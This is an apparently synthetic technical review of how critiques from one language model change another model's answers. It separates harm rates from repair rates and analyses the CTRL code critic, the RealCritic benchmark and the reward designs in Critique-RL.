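# Detecting persuasive critics by their effect on already-correct solutions

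## How a critique can change an answer without informing the solver

Large language models are often used in a critique-and-revise loop. A solver writes a solution, a critic reads the problem and the solution and writes comments, and the solver answers again with the comments in its input. Both are language models, and sometimes they are the same one. *RL4F* (2023), an early version of the loop, trained a separate critic and left the solver unchanged, so the final answer could improve only through the critique.

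A critique can change a solver's answer without pointing out a real error, so comparing the solver's scores before and after a critique is not a reliable way to grade the critic. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5.00. How much does he spend in 30 days? He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 packs of four, so the answer is $75, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got right. When prompted to review its answer and find problems with it, the model wrote that it had made a mistake. It correctly worked out that a pack lasts two days and that Terry spends $2.50 a day. But it then multiplied $2.50 by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

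The critic and solver were the same model here, but the effect doesn't depend on that. A confident claim of error, accompanied by mostly sound arithmetic, led the solver to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The same claim would have looked helpful if the first answer had been wrong and the second had happened to be right. "Pressure" is a useful word for anything in a critique that moves the solver regardless of whether the criticism is true, such as tone, claimed authority, repetition or a bare verdict of "wrong".

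### Four outcomes and two rates

A solution can be right or wrong before the critique and right or wrong after the revision, which gives four possible outcomes. Two rates summarise them. The harm rate is the share of initially right solutions that are wrong after revision, and the repair rate is the share of initially wrong solutions that are right after revision.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes as shares of the whole test set, which can obscure how often correct answers are broken. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, Mistral Large lost 6.0 percentage points to broken answers and gained 9.0 from repaired ones, for a net gain of 3.0. But only 9.5% of its initial answers were correct, so the harm rate (the share of correct answers broken) was 63%, while the repair rate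 (the share of wrong answers fixed) was about 10%.

Write A for accuracy before the critique, h for the harm rate and r for the repair rate. The right answers at the end are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the solver fixed:

accuracy after = A × (1 − h) + (1 − A) × r

The loop therefore raises accuracy only when r/h is greater than A/(1 − A). If the solver is right half the time, the repair rate r only has to exceed the harm rate h. If it is right 80% of the time, r has to be more than four times h, because there are four times as many correct answers to break as wrong ones to fix. The same critic can thus raise a weak solver's accuracy and lower a strong solver's.

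*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this identity from the law of total probability. It calls 1 − h, the chance that a right answer survives, the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". Despite its name, the confidence level doesn't measure how sure a model sounds. A solver can also get a high critique score without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones (discrimination), for example by changing every answer. In the paper's results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama3-8B and GLM4-9B both finish at 64.8% accuracy, but Llama3-8B has a harm rate of 14.0% and a repair rate of 29.8%, while GLM4-9B has rates of 22.9% and 45.5%.

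A hypothetical example with two critics shows this more clearly. A solver answers 100 yes/no questions chosen to be misleading and gets only 40 right.

| | Of 40 right answers | Of 60 wrong answers | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | breaks 2 (h = 5%) | repairs 12 (r = 20%) | 50 |
| Critic B | breaks 20 (h = 50%) | repairs 30 (r = 50%) | 50 |

Both critics raise the solver's score by ten points. With Critic A, the solver keeps most of its correct answers. Critic B's results are what we would expect if it tossed a coin for each question and told the solver to change its answer whenever the coin landed heads.

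An experiment can detect Critic B only if it has the critic review answers that are already correct, and much of the work on revision doesn't do this. Huang and colleagues point out that some early successes used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, which fixes the harm rate at zero by construction. GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Its accuracy rose to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-review without it.

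The two rates also have to come from the same kind of critique. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "unsupported-yielding" as giving up a right answer under pushback that contains no new information, and "rational-updating" as correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. These are sensible measures for studying a solver, but they can't grade a critic, because the accuracy identity doesn't apply when right and wrong answers are challenged with different kinds of messages.

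### What a critic with no information would produce

Suppose a critique carries no information but makes the solver drop its answer with probability s, whether that answer is right or wrong. The result depends on the kind of question.

With two options, a solver that drops one answer must choose the other, so every dropped right answer becomes wrong, every dropped wrong answer becomes right, and h = r = s. Accuracy changes by s × (1 − 2A), which always moves it towards one half. Critic B looked useful because its solver started below one half, so any random switching would have raised its accuracy.

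When a question has k options and the solver replaces a dropped answer with a random choice among the others, the harm rate is still h = s. The repair rate is r = s/(k − 1), because a solver that drops a wrong answer picks the right one only one time in k − 1. On four-option questions with s = 30%, harm is 30% and repair is 10%.

On open problems, the solver has to produce a number, a proof or a program, so dropping an answer means attempting the problem again. The repair rate is then s times the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after a failed one. The harm rate equals s only if the solver always gives a different answer. If it starts over without avoiding its old answer, it will often be right again, and the harm rate is s times the chance that a fresh attempt fails after a successful one. For example, if a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, an empty critique might make it redo half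 of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Suppose fresh attempts succeed 90% of the time on problems it solved before and 40% of the time on those it failed. It redoes 40 right solutions and loses 4, a harm rate of 5%. It redoes 10 wrong ones and fixes 4, a repair rate of 20%.

These are Critic A's rates. Accuracy stays at 80% because, when the second attempt is drawn from the same distribution as the first, right-then-wrong is exactly as common as wrong-then-right. A critique with no information produced these rates on open problems, but no single value of s can produce them on yes/no questions. Equal harm and repair rates therefore indicate pure pressure only on two-option questions, and a repair rate above the harm rate on open problems is not by itself evidence that the critique was informative.

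Real solvers roughly follow this pattern. Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to revise its answers either by repeating the question or by asking whether it was sure and telling it to reconsider. The challenge contains no more information than the repeated question. On BoolQ, challenging the model instead of repeating the question raised the harm rate by 31.4 points and the repair rate by 32.5, close to the equal increases that uninformed pressure predicts. On GSM8K, which has open numerical answers, it raised harm by 14.0 points and repair by 3.0. The results fit less well on MMLU, which has four options per question. Harm rose by 23.8 points, so random switching should have raised repair by about 8, but the reported increase was 22.9. (One score in the paper's table would make that 12.9, but its averages fit the larger figure.) With either figure, the solver's second choice was much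 better than random, so s/(k − 1) is probably more useful as a lower bound on repair than as a prediction.

For open problems, the baseline has to be measured. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that require specialist knowledge and a written answer, noted which grading requirements each first attempt failed, and counted how many of these the best later attempt met. Independent retries, made without feedback or the earlier answer, fixed 36.5% of the failed requirements. Retries after a bare notice of failure fixed 34.4%. Retries with feedback from a critic that didn't know the grading criteria fixed 36.8%, and those with feedback from a critic that did fixed 73.8%. Since independent retries did about as well as retries with the first critic, the 36.8% is not evidence that its feedback helped. The study gave feedback only after failures, so it can't show how these critics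 would have affected fully correct answers. However, Yen and colleagues did find revisions that met every request in the feedback and still failed because they broke a requirement the earlier attempt had satisfied.

Whether a bare verdict informs the solver depends on how often it is true. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models no feedback except that their previous answer was incorrect, and said so only when it was. Gemma-2-2B gained 10.7 points on a yes/no task about sports and 13.9 on five-option logic questions, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 on two sets of arithmetic word problems. As they note, "incorrect" nearly gives away the answer to a yes/no question, and it eliminates one option on a multiple-choice question. If a critic called every solution incorrect, the verdict would carry no information, and a compliant solver would replace every correct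 answer with a wrong one.

When critique is repeated, the two invented critics lead to different accuracies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied the accuracy identity over many rounds and showed that, if h and r stay constant, accuracy converges to r/(h + r) regardless of where it started. That limit is 80% for Critic A and 50% for Critic B. More generally, if uninformed pressure makes the solver switch at random among k options, accuracy converges to 1/k, which is chance. The theory matched measured accuracy over five rounds when the solver saw the question again with only its latest answer. Constant rates are a strong assumption in other settings, however. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. Multiple-choice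 answers rarely flipped in either direction, while open answers flipped often, mostly for the better in early rounds and increasingly for the worse in later ones.

### Harm that is not pressure

A high harm rate means that many correct answers become wrong after the critique, but this has at least three possible causes besides pressure from the critic.

Critics make honest mistakes. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, five models reviewed and revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the main cause was a review that identified a nonexistent problem. A solver that acts on a specific, plausible but false objection is working largely as intended, and the fault is the critic's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. I would be cautious about treating all of that 69.6% as honest mistakes,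 because the figure describes only what the reviews contained, and a false objection can persuade a solver through its content or its confident wording.

Solvers also change their answers without a critic. In the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, solvers were only asked the same question a second time, and the harm rate still ranged from 0.1% (Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K) to 24.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo on BoolQ). A critic paired with GPT-3.5 Turbo on BoolQ could show a harm rate of 24% without having caused any of it. When Llama3-8B was asked the BoolQ questions again, it dropped wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, although it wasn't told which were wrong. Unequal rates on two-option questions therefore show that either the critic or the solver has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it may be the solver.

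A critique can also change an answer simply by adding text to the prompt. Huang and colleagues describe feedback as an additional prompt. The solver's first answer responds to the question alone, while its second responds to the question plus the critique, and the extra text can skew the result even if it makes no case against the answer. The size of this effect varies by solver. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" broke no right answers in the more compliant models and 20% of them in GPT-5.2, though with 20 right answers per model that is four cases. The critic is partly responsible for this disruption, since commenting at length on every solution, sound or not, causes more of it than staying brief when it has found no errors.

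When a correct answer becomes wrong after a critique, there is rarely only one cause. The yogurt critique contained a multiplication error, the prompt that elicited it assumed the solution contained an error, and GPT-3.5 might have abandoned its answer of $75 if simply asked again. Measuring how much each factor contributes requires comparing harm rates across conditions that differ in only one of them.

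## Counting what a critic breaks and what it repairs: the CTRL code critic and the RealCritic benchmark

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, made part of that comparison for computer programs. They gave one solver's code to several critics and counted separately how many correct programs each critic broke and how many wrong ones it repaired. They trained one of the critics, CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), to make the solver's second attempt pass its tests.

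### How CTRL trains its critic

The solver is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, and it stays fixed throughout. The critic starts out as the same model. It reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, some suggestions and an overall judgment of "correct" or "incorrect". Its prompt instructs it not to give the solution. The solver rewrites the program after reading the critique, and unit tests then run the new version on set inputs and check whether its outputs are right.

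Training has two stages. In the first, Xie and colleagues run each program and add a hint about the result to the critic's prompt. If the program passes, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails every test, the hint is to ask for a fresh start. If it fails only some, the hint includes an input with the expected and actual outputs. The researchers then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic to write the same comments from the problem and program alone, which produces the supervised critic.

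The second stage is reinforcement learning. Write z for a problem together with the first program, c for the critique and y for the revised program, and let R(y) be 1 if y passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The critic Q, with parameters θ, should maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c drawn from Q_θ(c | z) and y drawn from π(y | z, c)

where π is the solver. In words, the critic's objective is the share of revised programs that pass. Only the revised code affects R, so a critique that prompts a lucky rewrite earns as much as one that finds the bug.

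For each z, the critic writes eight critiques, and the training algorithm compares each critique's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from them. It therefore learns from an already-correct program only when at least one of its critiques leads the solver to break it.

Xie and colleagues model repeated revision as a Markov chain, in which each result depends only on the one before. A correct program stays correct with probability p_cc, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability p_cw, so the harm rate is 1 − p_cc and the repair rate is p_cw. They simulate a solver that starts at 10% accuracy, with a "strong" critic (p_cc = 0.9, p_cw = 0.3) and a "weak" one (p_cc = 0.7, p_cw = 0.15). The weak critic's harm rate is twice its repair rate, but one round still raises accuracy from 10% to 20.5% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15)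 because 90% of the programs start out wrong.

### Reading the CodeContests table

The main results come from CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems on which Qwen2.5-Coder passes 7.88% on its first attempt. The last two columns below are converted from the published figures.

| Critic | Passing after revision | Repaired (points) | Broken (points) | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
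| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | +2.30 | −1.82 | 23% | 2.5% |
| Supervised critic | 8.36% | +3.52 | −3.03 | 38% | 3.8% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | +4.73 | −0.85 | 11% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | +4.85 | −2.06 | 26% | 5.3% |
| Untrained, with test results in view | 11.76% | +3.88 | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

The repaired and "broken" figures must be shares of all problems, although the paper defines the "broken" figure as "the fraction of initially correct solutions that become incorrect after revision", which would make it a harm rate. For the untrained critic, adding the repaired share to the initial accuracy and subtracting the broken share gives 7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36, exactly the reported score. If the figures were conditional rates, the score would be 0.0788 × 0.9818 + 0.9212 × 0.0230, or 9.86%. The other rows also add up, to within rounding.

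The harm rate is the broken share divided by 7.88, and the repair rate is the repaired share divided by 92.12. Few programs start out correct on a benchmark this hard, so the broken share is much smaller than the harm rate. CTRL's broken share is 0.85%, but it breaks about one in nine of the programs that were already correct.

The table also shows two pairs of critics with the same final score but different numbers of breaks and repairs. The untrained and supervised critics both finish at 8.36%, but the supervised one breaks many more correct programs and offsets this with more repairs. CTRL ties with the untrained critic that saw the test results, but that critic breaks no correct programs and repairs fewer wrong ones.

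These harm rates are based on few cases. All the percentages fit whole numbers out of 825 attempts, which would be 165 problems run with five random seeds. If so, only 65 programs were right at first, and the untrained, supervised and CTRL critics broke 15, 25 and 7 of them, respectively. The difference between the supervised critic and CTRL is probably real, but the difference between the untrained critic and CTRL is much less certain, especially since the 65 programs may include several answers to the same problem.

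### Why the supervised critic breaks the most

Xie and colleagues also graded the critics' judgments of "correct" and "incorrect". The supervised critic beat the untrained model, with a macro F1 of 68.55 against 61.19. F1 combines how many of the programs in a class the critic identifies with how often it is right when it names that class, and macro F1 is the average over the two classes. The researchers attribute the improvement to the test results on which the supervised critiques were based, and acknowledge that this critic often turns correct programs into incorrect ones.

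A closer look suggests that the supervised critic became worse at recognising right programs. The published table gives F1 scores of 88 to 96 for passing programs and 34 to 45 for failing ones, but the two headings are almost certainly swapped. A critic that scored 88 on a class of 65 programs would make too few mistakes to score only 34 on the other 760. With the headings exchanged, and assuming the same 7.88% pass rate, the F1 scores determine how often each critic said "incorrect":

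| Critic | Right programs judged incorrect | Wrong programs judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34% | 81% |
| Supervised | 63% | 96% |
| CTRL | 37% | 90% |

The supervised critic rejects nearly every program, which works well when 92% of them are wrong. Even its F1 on correct programs improves, because when it does call a program correct, it is right more often (about 47% of the time, up from 23%). *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a measure that doesn't reward rejecting nearly everything. It takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on wrong ones, which falls sharply if either is low. On the reconstructed figures, the untrained critic would score 73, the supervised critic 53 and CTRL 74.

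The first training stage probably explains the supervised critic's behaviour. The critic learned to imitate comments from a critic that was given the test results, but had to write its own without them. If most of the programs in its training set were wrong, as they are on CodeContests, it also learned that rejection is usually the right verdict. When it confidently tells the solver to discard a correct program and start over, the solver is likely to produce a wrong one, because it rarely succeeds on these problems.

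Reinforcement learning cut the number of correct programs broken from 25 to 7, partly by making the critic reject fewer correct programs. But CTRL still rejects about as many correct programs as the untrained model does, 24 against 22, and breaks half as many. In the paper's loop, revision stops once the critic judges a program correct. If that rule also applied to single rounds, a false rejection led to a broken program about two times in three with the untrained critic and less than one time in three with CTRL. CTRL's false objections may have been easier to act on without breaking the program, or easier for the solver to ignore, but the counts don't show which.

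Xie and colleagues also did not include a re-ask control, in which the solver tries again without a critique. CTRL's repair rate is only 5.1%, so retrying alone might account for much of it. If attempts at a problem are independent, the chance of success after a failure can't exceed the overall pass rate, here 7.88%, but it could come close. CTRL's revisions are also large rewrites, with an average similarity to the original code of 0.313, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.482 under self-critique.

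The ratio of repairs to breaks is better evidence that CTRL does more than prompt a second try. Independent retries on every problem would repair and break equal numbers of programs on average. If the solver retried only the programs that CTRL rejected, it would make about 2.4 repairs per break, because CTRL rejects 90% of wrong programs and 37% of right ones. The measured ratio is 39 to 7, or 5.6. For the untrained critic, the same calculation predicts about 2.4, but the measured ratio is only 1.3. The solver sampled its revisions less randomly than its first attempts, which could have raised the number of repairs, but it did this with both critics.

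### Other solvers and easier problems

The same paper covers two more benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (recent programming challenges) and MBPP+ (basic programming tasks), and a second solver, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Here are the results for one round of revision, again converted to rates, with the harm rate before the repair rate.

| Solver and benchmark | First-attempt accuracy | Untrained Qwen critic | GPT-4o critic | CTRL |
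|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 2.9% / 3.6% | 1.8% / 3.3% | 2.3% / 4.9% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.8% | 4.5% / 15.7% | 5.4% / 17.2% | 1.8% / 11.0% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.6% | 18.8% / 4.4% | 9.4% / 2.9% | 12.4% / 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 2.8% / 5.8% | 0.6% / 4.0% | 3.3% / 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.7% | 2.4% / 3.8% | 1.6% / 4.5% | 0.5% / 2.4% |

On MBPP+ with Qwen as solver, the untrained critic repaired almost one in six wrong programs but broke as many correct ones, so accuracy stayed at 77.83%. CTRL repaired the fewest wrong programs of the three critics but also broke the fewest correct ones, and it had the highest final accuracy, 78.84%. Correct programs initially outnumbered wrong ones by about 3.5 to 1, so breaking a given share of them would lower accuracy more than repairing the same share of wrong ones would raise it.

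The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. When GPT-4o wrote the LiveCodeBench solutions, CTRL broke more correct programs and repaired fewer wrong ones than either other critic, although it still raised the score slightly. On CodeContests, it repaired twice as many of GPT-4o's wrong programs as GPT-4o's own critiques did, with a somewhat higher harm rate. The harm rate also varies widely by task. When Qwen critiqued its own programs, it broke 23% of the correct ones on CodeContests but only 2.9% on LiveCodeBench, so a harm rate measures the combination of critic, solver and problem set.

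One of CTRL's published critiques suggests that advice that can fix a wrong program could also make a fast, correct one time out. The task is to count the stretches of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program added the two counts, so it counted some stretches twice. CTRL identified the overlap, then recommended checking every stretch with nested loops, which is simpler but much slower. Across LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of solutions revised under CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

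CTRL's stopping rule matters a great deal over repeated rounds. After five rounds on CodeContests, CTRL had repaired 9.21% of programs, up from 4.73% after one round, while the share it had broken was still 0.85%. If its one-round rates had stayed constant, as in a Markov chain, about 39% of the initially right programs would have been wrong by then, rather than 11%. A right program that CTRL accepts in the first round leaves the loop, so later critiques can't break it. Under the same rule, however, the untrained critic's harm rate rose from 23% to 31%.

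### What an all-wrong test set leaves out

*RealCritic* (2025) pairs problems from eight mathematics and science datasets with solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and scores each critique by whether the corrected solution is right. A separate version of the test contains only wrong solutions.

The all-wrong version can't show whether a critic pushes the solver to abandon right answers, because there are none at the start. Accuracy after revision is just the repair rate r, and the harm rate h has no effect on it. A critic that rejects every solution is always right in this version, and pressing the solver to try again never lowers accuracy. On the mixed version the score is (1 − h + r)/2, so losing a right answer lowers the score as much as repairing a wrong one raises it.

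The two versions can therefore rank the same critics in opposite orders. Suppose one critic repairs 40% of wrong solutions and breaks 30% of right ones, while another repairs 35% and breaks 15%. The first scores higher on the all-wrong set (40% to 35%), but the second scores higher on the mixed set (60% to 55%). If the wrong solutions in both sets are about equally hard to repair, the harm rate is h = 1 + r − 2 × (mixed score), where r is the score on the all-wrong set.

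Tang, Li and colleagues, who also built RealCritic, later used both versions of it to test a trained critic in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Their method, SCRIT, resembles CTRL's first stage. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes critiques while seeing a correct reference solution, then trains to write them without it. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they split the training examples evenly between right and wrong solutions. SCRIT raised the average score from 39.7% to 50.0% on wrong solutions and from 57.7% to 62.1% on the balanced set. By the same formula, the average harm rate rose only slightly, from about 24% to 26%, so most of the gain was genuine repair.

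However, the results behind this average differ greatly between datasets. The table shows two of these datasets, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-STEM (the science and mathematics parts of MMLU), with OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison.

| Dataset and critic | All-wrong score | Balanced score | Implied harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 16.3% | 31.1% | 54% |
| GPQA, SCRIT | 25.3% | 29.5% | 66% |
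| GPQA, o1-mini | 26.3% | 45.3% | 36% |
| MMLU-STEM, Qwen2.5-72B | 27.4% | 42.1% | 43% |
| MMLU-STEM, SCRIT | 50.7% | 64.7% | 21% |
| MMLU-STEM, o1-mini | 45.5% | 57.9% | 30% |

On MMLU-STEM, training SCRIT nearly doubled its repair rate and halved its harm rate, which could not result from pressure to change more answers alone. On GPQA, SCRIT and o1-mini repair about the same share of wrong solutions, but SCRIT breaks about two thirds of right answers and o1-mini about one third. Since GPQA questions have four options, random switching would produce a repair rate one third as high as the harm rate. That predicts repair rates of 18% for the untrained Qwen model and 22% for SCRIT, close to the measured 16% and 25%. For o1-mini it predicts 12%, less than half the measured 26%. SCRIT's training therefore made Qwen change more answers on GPQA without making it much better at choosing which ones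 to change. After training, scores on Minerva Math and College Math also rose on the all-wrong set and fell on the balanced set.

A mixed set of right and wrong solutions shows this only if the results for each are kept separate. On RealCritic's mixed set, a critic that never changes anything scores 50%, and so does one that makes a solver switch half its answers at random on yes/no questions. *RealCritic* reports changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right as shares of all items, like the CTRL tables. Because half the solutions in the mixed set start out right, these shares must be doubled to give the rate of change within each group.

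Both versions of RealCritic also have the same model write the critique and the correction. A strong model can therefore ignore the given solution, solve the problem itself and receive full credit as a critic. Using a separate solver reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 acted as critic for a coding agent on 50 software-repair tasks. When its prompt asked for detailed comments, in 23 of the 50 cases more than 30% of the lines in the final code came straight from the critic. Those repairs reflect the critic's programming ability as well as the quality of its criticism.

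### Later critics

The critics in the CTRL and RealCritic tables are 2024 models or fine-tuned versions of them, so their rates are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Newer papers have changed how critics are trained more than how their effects are reported. *RefCritic* (2025), like Xie and colleagues, found supervised tuning insufficient, and added reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate judgment as well as successful revision. *ToolRM* (2025) trained a critic for models that call software tools and reports that its critiques raised average accuracy by 11.4 points over no critic. The same critic raised it by 9.4 points before training. Because these figures are averages over all samples, the 2.0 points added by training could come from more repairs, fewer broken answers, or a large rise in repairs partly offset by more broken answers.

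*ExecuCritic* (2026) goes beyond CTRL by training the critic and the coder together, so that the critic learns from the mistakes the coder currently makes. As the coder improves during training, more of the programs that reach the critic are already correct. A harm rate that made almost no difference at 8% accuracy then breaks a substantial number of correct programs.

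## How the training reward makes a critic timid or pushy: Critique-RL and ReCrit

CTRL rewards its critic when the revised program passes, regardless of whether the solver's previous program was correct. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward and two others. Two of the three made the critic too reluctant to object, and the third made it too eager.

### Three rewards and the critics they produce

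These preliminary experiments used word problems from GSM8K and Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues first trained a solver to answer questions and to revise its answers by following critiques, then kept it fixed. They fine-tuned the critic only on example critiques that had led to correct revisions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The three rewards depend only on whether the answer was right before and after the critique. The final-correctness reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise. The improvement reward is correctness after revision minus correctness before. The repair-weighted reward is 1.0 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

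| Before → after | Final correctness | Improvement | Repair-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final-correctness and improvement rewards led to fewer broken answers but hardly more repairs. Xi and colleagues call the resulting critics conservative because the critics encouraged the solver to keep its answer. The repair-weighted reward produced an aggressive critic, which repaired more wrong answers but kept breaking right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right or wrong solutions and less accurate on the other kind.

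It makes sense that the final-correctness and improvement rewards had similar effects, because for any given first solution they differ by a constant that the critic can't influence. Under both, breaking a right answer lowers the reward as much as repairing a wrong one raises it. Under the repair-weighted reward, a break lowers the reward only a fifth as much as a repair raises it.

Timid critics also appear in other setups. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, a single model solves problems and critiques its own steps. After supervised training, it judged only 4% of its answers wrong, although 27% were. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers and correct formatting modestly improved its detection of errors.

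### When pressure pays

Suppose a critic pushes harder for changes to every solution without getting better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the harm and repair rates both rise by 10 percentage points. If half of the first solutions are wrong, this adds 0.05 repairs and 0.05 breaks per problem. Under the repair-weighted reward, the critic's reward rises by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 per problem. Under the other two rewards, the change is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

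The reward gained from the extra pressure depends on the solver's initial accuracy A. It is 0.1 × (1 − A) − 0.1 × A under the final-correctness and improvement rewards, and 0.1 × (1 − A) − 0.02 × A under the repair-weighted reward.

| First solutions that are right | Final correctness or improvement | Repair-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | +0.084 | +0.090 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.040 |
| 66% | −0.032 | +0.021 |
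| 90% | −0.080 | −0.008 |

Under a correctness reward, indiscriminate pressure therefore doesn't raise the critic's reward on a balanced set, but it does when most of the training solutions are wrong. Under the repair-weighted reward, it does so whenever the solver is right less than five times in six. On the GSM8K test questions, the solver used by Xi and colleagues was right 66% of the time before any critique. At that accuracy, pressure lowers the critic's reward under the two schemes that produced conservative critics and raises it under the one that produced an aggressive critic.

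The same calculations show how likely a solution must be to be wrong before the critic should object to it. Suppose the question is yes/no and the solver always follows the critic. Under the final-correctness reward, objecting raises the expected reward when the critic's estimated probability that the solution is right is below 50%. Under the repair-weighted reward, objecting raises it even when that estimate is 80%. A critic that could always distinguish right solutions from wrong ones would maximize either reward by approving the right ones and objecting to the wrong ones, so the weights matter only when the critic is uncertain.

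Equal increases in the two rates are realistic only for two-option questions. On open problems like GSM8K's, plain retries repair as many answers as they break. The final-correctness reward then gives nothing for pressure, while the repair-weighted reward gives a net 0.8 for each pair of one repair and one break. Under pressure, real solvers can also break more answers than they repair. If a solver is right 66% of the time, the changes Yang and colleagues measured when they challenged Llama3-8B on GSM8K (harm up 14 points, repair up 3) would lose reward under all three schemes.

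CTRL shows that rewarding pressure doesn't always make a critic pushy. If only about 8% of the training programs were right, as on CodeContests, its reward would have strongly favoured pressure that raised the correction rate and the harm rate equally. Yet Xie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered the harm rate. This is probably because starting over rarely succeeds on such hard problems, and finding an actual bug brings more reward.

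### Training the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic's judgment before its influence on the solver. In the first stage, the critic receives 1 if its verdict on the original solution matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't. The revised answer plays no part, so a critique can't earn more by being more persuasive. In the second stage, the reward is

final correctness + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if not)

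with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its description of the experiments and 0.9 in its sensitivity tests, so it isn't clear how much weight the verdict had in the main results.

For those results, Xi and colleagues trained critics on a mixture of GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). With the 3-billion-parameter models, the two-stage critic's verdicts were right 87.4% of the time on GSM8K, 82.8% on MATH and 69.9% on AQuA. A critic trained by CTRL's method on the same tasks was right 76.7%, 69.3% and 62.2% of the time. Since the solver was right on 36.9% of the MATH problems, a critic that rejected every solution would have been right 63.1% of the time there, only 6.2 points below the CTRL-style critic.

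The paper plots the harm and repair rates during training but doesn't tabulate their final values. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, calculate how much harm can be consistent with a given change in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, anywhere from 0% to 20% of all answers may have gone from right to wrong, with repairs exceeding that share by 10 percentage points.

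Another experiment narrows this range. Xi and colleagues also ran the critics with an answer key that showed which solutions were right, so the critic only had to help with the wrong ones. On GSM8K, the two-stage critic then raised accuracy from 66.0% to 78.7%, compared with 75.9% without the key. If the solver keeps every right answer when the key is present, and repairs at least as many wrong ones as it does without the key, then broken answers lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points in the run without the key. The same reasoning gives a range for the repair rate.

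| Task and critic | Accuracy after revision | Right verdicts | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, supervised | 69.1% | 76.3% | 9–13% | at most 2% |
| GSM8K, CTRL's method | 70.6% | 76.7% | 13–18% | at most 2% |
| GSM8K, two-stage | 75.9% | 87.4% | 29–37% | at most 4% |
| MATH, supervised | 44.2% | 66.5% | 12–18% | at most 11% |
| MATH, CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% | 15–21% | at most 11% |
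| MATH, two-stage | 48.6% | 82.8% | 19–26% | at most 13% |

On GSM8K, the two-stage critic repaired far more wrong answers than the other critics. Even the bottom of its range is above the top of theirs. It is unclear whether it also broke fewer right answers. Xi and colleagues report that the harm rate fell during the second stage of training, but the final scores are consistent with the two-stage critic causing either more or less harm than the others.

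The ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, suggest that the verdict reward matters more than exactly how revisions are rewarded. On MATH, dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage cut correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7% and accuracy from 48.6% to 47.3%. Keeping both but switching to the repair-weighted reward, which had produced the aggressive critic, left correct verdicts at 82.0% and accuracy at 47.7%. This fits the threshold calculation, since a critic that is seldom unsure has few chances to gain from pressure. However, the accuracy differences are only about a point.

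*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern with critics of generated web pages. Rewarding only the verdict worked better on one benchmark, and rewarding only the page's improvement worked better on another. Combining the two rewards from the start still worked less well than introducing them in stages.

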